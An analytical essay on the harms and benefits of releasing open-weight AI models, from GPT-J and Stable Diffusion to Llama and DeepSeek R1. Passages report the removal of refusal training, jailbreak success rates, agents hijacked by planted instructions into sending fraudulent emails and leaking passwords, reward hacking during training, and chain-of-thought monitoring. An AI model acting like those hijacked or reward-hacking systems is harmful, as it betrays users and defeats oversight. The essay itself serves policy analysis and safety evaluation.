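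People who wanted to misuse a language model had more freedom with BLOOM than with GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected. It had prepared for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. BLOOM's licence also prohibited misuse, with 13 restrictions on behaviour according to *BLOOM* (2022), but BigScience could not monitor what people did with their copies. An OpenAI employee had told Shevlane that such licences are not practically enforceable around the world.

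The best-known misuse of these open models involved GPT-J. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from a notoriously offensive 4chan board, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. He then ran bots on the same board, and *Automated Trolling* reports that they made about 30,000 posts in a few days. The Gradient noted that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning this. The hosting site Hugging Face took the model down.

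It is less clear whether the bots hurt anybody. Fortune (2022) reported that Kilcher asked critics for a concrete example of harm and complained that he didn't get one. A DeepMind engineer replied that the bots had amplified the board's existing opinions and might have pushed somebody over the edge. OpenAI would presumably have closed the account of a customer who tried this with GPT-3, so the release of GPT-J did make the stunt easier. But the Middlebury experiments suggest that Kilcher could have done something cruder with GPT-2. The research that the open models made possible outweighs one disputed prank.

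### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Image generators are a harder case for defenders of open release. In April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It had removed many sexual and violent images from the training data so that the model would be worse at producing them. It also rejected requests that broke its rules, restricted realistic images of real people's faces, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. In May, Google described a comparable model, Imagen, but declined to release it. It cited the danger of misuse and warned that one of the image collections it had trained on contained pornography and racist material.

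On 22 August Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with academic researchers in Munich and the company Runway. The model was small enough to run on a good home computer. Its licence prohibited harmful uses, and users could disable the model's filter for explicit images. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that a few companies should not control such a powerful creative tool, and that people were responsible for using it ethically and legally. Five weeks later OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list. It credited improved safeguards, though the arrival of a free competitor may also have contributed.

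Earlier open image models produced much poorer pictures, so Stable Diffusion both improved quality and let people use it without supervision. Someone else would probably have published a similar model before long, since the main methods were public and Mostaque put the cost of training at about $600,000. But another developer might have filtered the training data first, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2, released that November. Many users disliked the result and kept using the older versions. Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, long after other people had copied it.

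The clearest harm is the generation of sexual images of children. In June 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-protection charity, reported that realistic computer-generated images were less than 1 per cent of the files in a community of offenders they had studied, but that the share had been rising since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released. In October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, published a study of one dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The foundation stressed that offenders could download what they needed and work offline, where no company could detect them.

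The timing of the rise does not prove its cause, but there is more direct evidence. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a man in Wisconsin with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. In December 2023 the Stanford researchers had also reported more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection that Stable Diffusion's developers had used for training. They could not show how much those images had affected the model, which may be able to produce abuse images by combining what it learned separately about children and about adult pornography. That possibility is a strong reason to remove pornography from the training data of any open image model.

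The problem has since grown and spread to video. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that it had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Stable Diffusion makes still images, so it can't be blamed for these videos, and newer open video models are a more likely source. A developer's control over a hosted model also protects people only if the developer uses it. In the same month, the foundation said it had found criminal images of girls that users appeared to have made with Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot.

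Whether Stable Diffusion did more harm than good depends on how one weighs this kind of abuse against the benefits to a very large number of artists, researchers and hobbyists, and no study has settled that. It is easier to argue that Stability AI was wrong to release an unfiltered model. By August 2022 OpenAI had already filtered its training data, and Google had publicly warned about a dataset closely related to the one Stability AI used. A filtered model would have kept most of the benefits. Stability AI changed its practice three months later, which suggests that it came to a similar view, but by then it could not withdraw the first version.

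Stable Diffusion therefore comes closest of the three to meeting all four premises. In the table, the GPT-2 column covers the Brown students' release, and the GPT-3 column covers GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM together.

| Premise | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release supplied everyone, for good | Yes | Yes for GPT-J and BLOOM, though few people could run BLOOM; no for OPT-175B | Yes, even on home computers |
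| Others were holding back for safety | Yes, though some mainly feared criticism | Partly; OpenAI also wanted revenue | Yes, at OpenAI and Google |
| People could not otherwise get the capability, then or soon | Barely true; the release was about eleven weeks early | True mainly of unsupervised use | Yes, probably for some months |
| The release did net harm and the releaser misjudged it | No sign of it | No good evidence of it | Serious harm, net effect unsettled; using unfiltered data was a misjudgment |

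## Meta's Llama releases

Language models near the frontier cost far more to train than Stable Diffusion did, and Meta was one of the few companies that could afford to train them. In 2023 and 2024 it released the weights of some of the strongest. Its LLaMA models, later written Llama, are therefore a better test than Stable Diffusion of how much one developer can add by releasing weights. One set of Meta's weights also became public without the company's approval.

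### LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) describes training fairly small models on much more text than usual, which makes training more expensive but the finished model cheap to run. The version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of its size. The largest was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, which DeepMind and Google had described about eleven months earlier without releasing them.

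The safety tests in the paper covered toxic language, social bias and false answers. Touvron and colleagues reported no tests of whether the models could help with weapons or hacking, and the main models had no refusal training. Meta relied instead on controlling access. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

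This arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Approved applicants already had complete copies, so nobody needed to break into Meta's computers. One user proposed adding the link to Meta's code page to save the company bandwidth. Meta kept its application process and asked hosting sites to remove copies, but it couldn't remove the ones people had already downloaded.

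Meta had decided to withhold LLaMA from the general public, but weak security allowed the weights to leak. Sharing weights with many approved people is fragile for the same reason that withholding by many developers is, because a single person or developer can undo it. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with 100 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access. Anyone with a copy and an internet connection could leak LLaMA, whereas a rival developer would have needed the money to train a model before releasing one. OpenAI's customers could not have leaked GPT-3, because they never held a copy.

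Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. On 13 March researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that followed instructions. They had made it for less than $600 by distillation, using 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. They soon took down their public demo, citing costs and safety, but left the data and training code online. The Stanford team had obtained LLaMA with Meta's permission, but most of the hobbyists who copied the method relied on the leaked model.

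### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread, because so little protected it, and that the company seemed not to have meaningfully assessed the risks. They noted that LLaMA had complied with a request for a message in which the writer poses as somebody's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT had refused. They asked what Meta had done to assess the risks and prevent abuse.

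Their complaint criticized both Meta's security and the damage from the leak. The security was clearly inadequate for a model that Meta wanted to keep among researchers. It is less clear whether the leak did much damage, since a fraudster hardly needs a language model to write a short message asking for money.

Meta's most visible response was to release its next model, Llama 2, on 18 July. Almost anyone could download it and use it commercially. Only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. Meta also banned certain uses and did not let people use the model's outputs to improve other language models.

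Meta did much more safety work on Llama 2 than on the first Llama. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Llama 2* that more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, had tried to provoke harmful answers. Over several months of retraining, the number of harmful answers a tester could get per hour from a small version fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The testers also tried to get help with weapons, and the team described what they found as marginal. Meta delayed a 34-billion-weight version because it had not had time to test it enough, but released one twice as large.

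Most of the tests examined the model as Meta released it. That autumn, researchers showed they could remove the refusal training from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. At a closed Senate meeting in September, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology described doing something similar for $800 and getting dangerous biological information from the model. Zuckerberg reportedly replied that the same information was already online. If that was true, removing the safeguards mattered little, and the dispute was about what the model gave users beyond what they could find with a search engine.

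### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta tried to measure how much Llama 3.1 405B would help attackers before publishing it on 23 July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials. In one, 62 employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking exercises first without the model and then with it. In the other, pairs of people spent six hours planning fictitious chemical or biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well. Neither trial found a significant benefit from the model. Trials this small could miss a modest benefit, but they bear much more directly on the senators' question than a count of rude answers does.

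The scores below compare Meta's models with earlier closed models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each developer published its own scores, and test conditions differed slightly.

| Meta's model | Score | Comparable closed model | Score | Meta's model came later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B (February 2023) | 63 | PaLM (Google) | 69 | Almost 11 months |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 69 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 70 | Almost 8 months, counting from ChatGPT |
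| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 87 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86 | 16 months |

Even the first LLaMA scored far above GPT-3, the model EleutherAI had set out to copy, which had scored 44. Llama 2 was much weaker at programming than its general score suggests. When the 405-billion-parameter model appeared, OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly stronger and only ten weeks old. For the first time, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one looked small.

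### What people did with the models

Meta counted more than 60,000 models derived from Llama on Hugging Face by August 2024, and a billion Llama downloads by March 2025. The download count includes repeated downloads by the same users, so it is a poor measure of how many people downloaded Llama.

Safety researchers benefited early from Meta's releases. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) adjusted Alpaca's internal signals as it answered and raised its share of truthful answers on one test from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done that experiment on GPT-4. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used models built on LLaMA to find text that defeated refusal training, and found that it often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models too. They warned the companies before publishing. Their work helped defenders, but it also suggested that a downloadable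 model can help people attack closed ones.

Chinese developers also built on Llama. In November 2023 the start-up 01.AI published Yi-34B, which used Llama's design but had weights the company trained itself. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights for military questions, using only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that it prohibited such use and that one outdated model was irrelevant beside China's own spending on AI. The second point is persuasive, because by then Chinese companies had published better models of that size. But Meta's prohibition had not stopped the researchers. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

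The best-documented misuse is in propaganda. In May 2024 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was probably using OpenAI's models to rewrite news articles. In September 2025 it reported that the network had switched to uncensored versions of Llama 3 running on its own computers. CopyCop lost little by switching, and OpenAI could no longer supervise its use. In February 2025 OpenAI also closed accounts that had used ChatGPT to get help with software for monitoring protests in Western countries. The software appeared to run on Llama. Both groups also used closed models, so Llama was more convenient than necessary for them.

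### What would have come without Llama

Falcon is good evidence that substitutes for LLaMA were already on the way. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi began training its 40-billion-weight version in December 2022, before Meta had announced anything, and published it in May 2023. It scored lower than the largest LLaMA on MMLU. But in September the institute released a 180-billion-weight version that slightly outscored Llama 2, which was then seven weeks old.

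Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen are less independent of Meta. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on LLaMA there. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had 7 billion weights and beat the 13-billion version of Llama 2. Those two founders already knew how Meta had built LLaMA, so Mistral could probably have made something similar if Meta had published nothing. Alibaba's engineers openly took LLaMA's design as their starting point, but they could have done so from the LLaMA paper alone. By the end of November 2023, their largest model was well ahead of Llama 2.

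Open-weight competitors to Meta's 405-billion-parameter model appeared even sooner. The day after Meta's release, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2, a somewhat weaker model, for research use only. In September 2024 Alibaba released a Qwen model less than a fifth of the size and reported that it was competitive with Meta's. In December DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than Meta's model on MMLU.

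So Llama probably brought most of these capabilities to the public a few months early. The effect was greatest in the spring of 2023, when people had the leaked weights about three months before Falcon was released. Llama also gave hobbyists a common set of models to build tools around, which may have sped up everyone else's work. That effect is hard to measure, but it could make a few months an underestimate.

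The first premise of the argument against a release therefore holds for Llama. A single release made a model permanently available to everyone, and in the case of the original LLaMA, a leak had the same effect. Few people could run the 405-billion-parameter model themselves, but many companies sold access to it, and smaller versions ran on laptops.

The second premise is only partly true. Google had withheld PaLM, and when OpenAI published GPT-4's scores in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method, citing both competition and safety. But both companies were also selling, or about to sell, access to these models.

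The third premise is true for short periods and mainly of unsupervised use. Anyone could already ask ChatGPT most of what they could ask Llama 2. Llama removed the protection that closed developers got from monitoring their users, but for these models that protection was modest. Spammers and propagandists gained some freedom. In its own trials, Meta found no sign that Llama 3.1 gave much help to people seeking to commit mass killings.

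### Meta's rule for withholding a model

In February 2025 Meta adopted a rule that resembles the third premise. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) names catastrophic outcomes that a model might help cause, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected company network or the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential steps toward that outcome. It then sorts models into three levels.

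| Level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable a threat scenario, with no way to mitigate the risk | Stop development |
| High | Give significant help towards a scenario without enabling it | Not release it unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the case |

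A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This is a demanding test. If two companies have equally dangerous models and an attacker could use either, each company could truthfully conclude that its own model was not critical, because the attacker could use the other.

The high level covers some of these cases, since significant help is enough to block a release. But Meta defined help as an improvement over what people could do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If a rival has already published a model as good as Meta's, Meta's model adds little help by this definition. One careless release could make a second one permissible under Meta's rules. That is reasonable if the first release has already done all the damage, but it works badly if the existing model is hard to get or slightly weaker, or if several companies are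 each waiting for another to release first.

Meta set no numerical limits because it considered the science of testing inadequate, and it left the final judgment to senior managers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the cybersecurity threshold very high and the proposed safeguards unpromising. Meta's examples of safeguards included filtering requests and blocking users in certain countries, neither of which works once someone has downloaded the weights. Meta did commit to testing models with the tools that attackers might add and to considering how the models would be released.

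Meta replaced this framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main question is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Two equally dangerous models can both meet this test. Unique enablement remains one of two routes to the critical level. To decide whether a catastrophic outcome is new enough to be covered, Meta now considers whether people could already cause it without general-purpose AI, so a rival's model can no longer exclude an outcome. Meta also added loss of human control over AI as a third area of risk. As before, it may release a dangerous model once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

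### From Llama to Muse

Meta had begun to close its models before it rewrote the framework. In April 2025 it published two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released. Press reports blamed disappointing performance, so withholding Behemoth is not an example of restraint. In July 2024 Zuckerberg had presented open release as the way forward for AI, but a year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

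On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI laboratory, and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the model's risk as acceptable when deployed inside the company's Meta AI product, but did not cover copies running on other people's computers. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reported concern among developers who had built on Llama, and linked the decision to withhold the weights to Meta's product plans and its wish to compete for business customers. Safety may have played a part, but the commercial motive is enough to explain the decision.

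Meta partly reversed course on 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. Zuckerberg published an essay alongside it on the danger of concentrated control over AI (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). He also promised developers access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said more specifically that the company was preparing to publish the model's weights. In early September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that version (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

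The promised weights appeared on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they belong to version 1.2. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that the extra safety training had lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point. That is a small loss if the training still works after users modify the model.

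Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its framework's thresholds for release, and put detailed results in the documentation that came with the model. The full evaluation report was to follow "soon". Since Meta cannot recall the weights, outside experts should have been able to read the full report before the release.

The licence is stricter than Llama 2's. According to Lambert, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model, and the terms also cover its outputs and any models derived from it. He expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Kitson reported that Wang expects Chinese developers to use the model and welcomes their use of it.

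Three days before publishing those weights, Meta had begun selling its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, only through its own services. Lambert placed them behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He ranked Muse Spark Open below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Chinese companies had published in the summer. People could already download stronger models, so Meta's release did little to offset other developers' restraint. By the autumn of 2026, the capability of the best open-weight model depended on what Chinese developers chose to publish.

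## DeepSeek R1 and the publication of a method OpenAI had withheld

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model whose weights anyone could download, and explained how it had trained the model. Four months earlier OpenAI had announced a model of the same kind, o1, but had withheld both the weights and the training method. Meta's releases had mostly given people finished models, while R1 also gave other developers a way to improve their own.

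### What OpenAI withheld

Before o1 answers a question, it writes a long chain of thought in which it works through the problem, checks steps and tries alternatives. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more reasoning per question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9 per cent for the older GPT-4o.

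Competitors now knew that the approach worked, but not how OpenAI had chosen the training problems, scored the attempts or adjusted the weights. Users saw a summary instead of the chain of thought itself, although OpenAI charged API customers for the hidden text, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI said it had hidden the chain of thought after weighing "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring". It hoped to monitor the text for warning signs, such as a model trying to manipulate its user. For that to work, OpenAI could not train the model to write only acceptable reasoning, because the model might then leave out those signs. But without that training, the reasoning might contain objectionable material, and OpenAI did not want "an unaligned chain of thought directly visible to users".

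OpenAI's decision to hide the chain of thought counts as restraint, but its motives were mixed. Monitoring the model and protecting users from objectionable text are safety reasons. Competitive advantage is a commercial reason, since a rival could use visible reasoning as training data, and user experience is a matter of product design. OpenAI gave no reason for withholding the training method, and the wish to keep a trade secret is enough to explain it.

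Another developer's release also could not undermine OpenAI's safety reasons, because OpenAI could still monitor o1's reasoning and hide it from users after R1 appeared. OpenAI did lose all or part of its lead over competitors. The premise that others were holding back for safety is therefore much weaker here than for GPT-2 or Stable Diffusion.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model with almost no conditions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* and published an expanded version in *Nature* in September 2025. The training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to predict text.

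DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. In mathematics, the main reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in separate, labelled places. Nothing rewarded one style of reasoning over another. The team avoided using a second neural network to score answers to reasoning problems because long training tends to produce answers that exploit the scoring network's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

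The team turned these rewards into changes in the weights with a technique called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers (16 in this case), and answer i earns a reward r_i. The answer's advantage, A_i, is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

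Suppose four of the sixteen answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, the comparison provides no information. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore leaves such questions out of training.

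The full quantity that training tries to increase is

J = average of [ min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ] − β D

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the adjusted weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip function limits ρ_i to a range around 1, so that there is no benefit to changing an answer's probability too far in one update, and ε sets the width of that range. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

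PPO, an older and widely used technique, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which is simpler and saves memory and computing. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on a smaller model, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so a developer without GRPO could probably have managed with PPO.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The team made the more usable R1 in four stages:

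1. They fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. They had made these by having people and another DeepSeek model rewrite R1-Zero's correct answers.
2. They applied reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked answers, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
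4. They finished with more reinforcement learning, using checkable answers for reasoning and neural-network judges for helpfulness and harmlessness. The judges' scores counted only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

Guo and colleagues also described approaches that had failed. They tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and searching through possible answers as the Go program AlphaGo searches through moves, but neither worked well enough at scale. Early experiments on models with 7 and 16 billion weights produced little improvement. Competitors could avoid spending money on the same failed approaches, but they still had to find their own problems and examples because DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

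DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by distillation, in which it fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the 800,000 examples from the third stage. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME. When the team instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen model of that size, it scored 47.0 per cent. A small developer could therefore gain more from R1's outputs than from its training method.

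### Scores and costs

The scores below, from the expanded paper, compare R1 with GPT-4o and the December 2024 version of o1, which was slightly better than the version OpenAI announced in September.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 9.3 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 49.9 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
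| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | 38.8 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code, %) | 16.0 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts, %) | 38.2 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China, so the test conditions may differ. Some older problems may also have been in R1's training data. The 2025 AIME is a fairer test because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1. R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent. R1 had roughly caught up with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but was further behind in factual knowledge and some practical coding.

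DeepSeek released its first estimate of R1's training cost with the *Nature* paper, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The company used 512 Nvidia H800 chips. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, R1 took 41,000, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000.

The $294,000 figure covers only the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, not the preparatory experiments on smaller models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of the underlying base model at about $6 million more. The method was therefore cheap for a developer that already had a good base model, since it added only about 5 per cent to the cost. DeepSeek had also published its own base model, so a competitor did not need to train one.

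### What would have happened without R1

Most parts of the recipe were public before R1. *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) introduced GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *Tulu 3* (November 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and credited earlier researchers with using it for mathematics. The institute used PPO and applied the training as a finishing step on a model it had already fine-tuned. It reported improvements on particular tests, but no gain in mathematics comparable to o1's.

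Alibaba released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, on 27 November. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called it clearly inspired by o1. In DeepSeek's later tests, it solved 50 per cent of the 2024 AIME, while o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI had let people use in September, solved 45 per cent. By that measure, an open-weight model had matched o1-preview in mathematics after only eleven weeks, although QwQ was still far behind in science. Alibaba had not published its method with the weights, and a forum post, *New o1-like model QwQ beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 32B*, noted that it was unclear when training details would follow. DeepSeek had also shown a reasoning model by then, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities*.

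The strongest evidence that the method was about to spread anyway is Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi k1.5, published in the same month as R1. DeepLearning.AI's *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* presented the two models as parallel cases of learning to reason better through reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek had published nothing, other developers could still have read about a comparable approach that January.

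DeepSeek may have needed OpenAI's outputs to build R1, as media reports suggested at the time. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model had probably picked up AI-written text from the web. To test whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The method evidently works without o1's reasoning to copy, though the test doesn't show that R1 would have been as good without OpenAI's outputs.

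Replications followed within days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues had put one, TinyZero, online by 24 January, according to the reference list of *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026). Later in 2025 DeepScaleR's developers, cited in *RLVE* (2025), reported that a model with 1.5 billion weights had surpassed o1-preview. It probably did so only in a narrow area, since DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 33.8 per cent on graduate-level science, compared with 73.3 for o1-preview. *QwQ-32B* (Willison, 2025) notes that Alibaba released a new QwQ with 32 billion weights in March and reported that it performed comparably to R1. Alibaba credited reinforcement learning, but it had started on reasoning models before R1 and might have reached the same point without R1.

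Researchers also applied the method to software engineering, where Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because checking each attempt took too long. By March 2025, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) had described SWE-RL, which combined GRPO with a simple rule that compared a model's software repairs with the real ones. Its medium-sized model solved 41 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a very good result for that size.

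Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Sun may well be right, but a paper can influence a whole field without speeding it up much. R1 showed that a simple form of reinforcement learning was enough to reach o1's level, which was valuable to anyone choosing between harder approaches. This probably saved companies already working on reasoning models a few months at most. Academic groups and small companies gained more, because they could not have afforded to find this out by trial and error.

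### Safety tests

The expanded paper includes a long safety evaluation, with some results from April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download. Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 test questions about crime, discrimination, harm to people and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. They also combined questions from this set with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. The table gives the percentage of replies that an OpenAI model judged unsafe.

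| Model | Plain questions | Questions with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, weights alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

DeepSeek's filter looks for suspicious words in a conversation and has a second model review anything it finds. It worked well, although it led the service to reject 87 per cent of the jailbreak questions. For someone who downloads R1, the relevant result is the one for the weights alone, which with jailbreaks was far worse than any other in the table. Guo and colleagues described the safety of the model without the filter as moderate, which fits its results on plain questions but not its result with jailbreaks. They advised companies that offer R1 to add their own filter.

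R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so the large difference between them must come from the later training. R1's reasoning text also lowered its safety score. On another set of harmful requests, the bare R1 scored 58 out of 100 for safety when the testers hid its chain of thought and 35 when they included it. Many of the failures on that test involved only copyrighted song lyrics, but the result still supports OpenAI's worry about showing users a reasoning model's full chain of thought.

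The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar weakness in later DeepSeek models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, covers R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.

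CAISI is not a neutral judge. The Trump administration had told it to assess Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". It also compared R1 with much newer models, including GPT-5. But DeepSeek's own figure of 86 per cent for the original R1 makes the 94 per cent for its successor credible. The American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the comparison was not simply between open-weight and closed models.

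These results matter less for the argument about restraint than they might seem to. A determined person could have removed even excellent refusals by fine-tuning R1. The tests also measured whether the models would comply with a request, not whether the answer would help somebody do something they could not do otherwise. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable, but they published no trial of the kind Meta ran for Llama 3.1. Weak refusals do make casual misuse easier, and susceptibility to hijacking endangers businesses that adopt the model. DeepSeek should have published its safety results with the weights, so those businesses knew from the start that they needed a filter.

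### What people gained

By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model. Researchers could read its full chain of thought, which OpenAI did not allow for o1.

That reasoning text reflects more than reinforcement learning, however. DeepSeek had people rewrite early examples in a friendly first-person style, and it warned that the vivid result might lead users to trust the model too much. It then trained R1's reasoning to be harmless, which OpenAI had avoided for fear of undermining its monitoring. DeepSeek also published the weights of R1-Zero, which is better for some research because its training rewarded only its answers and format.

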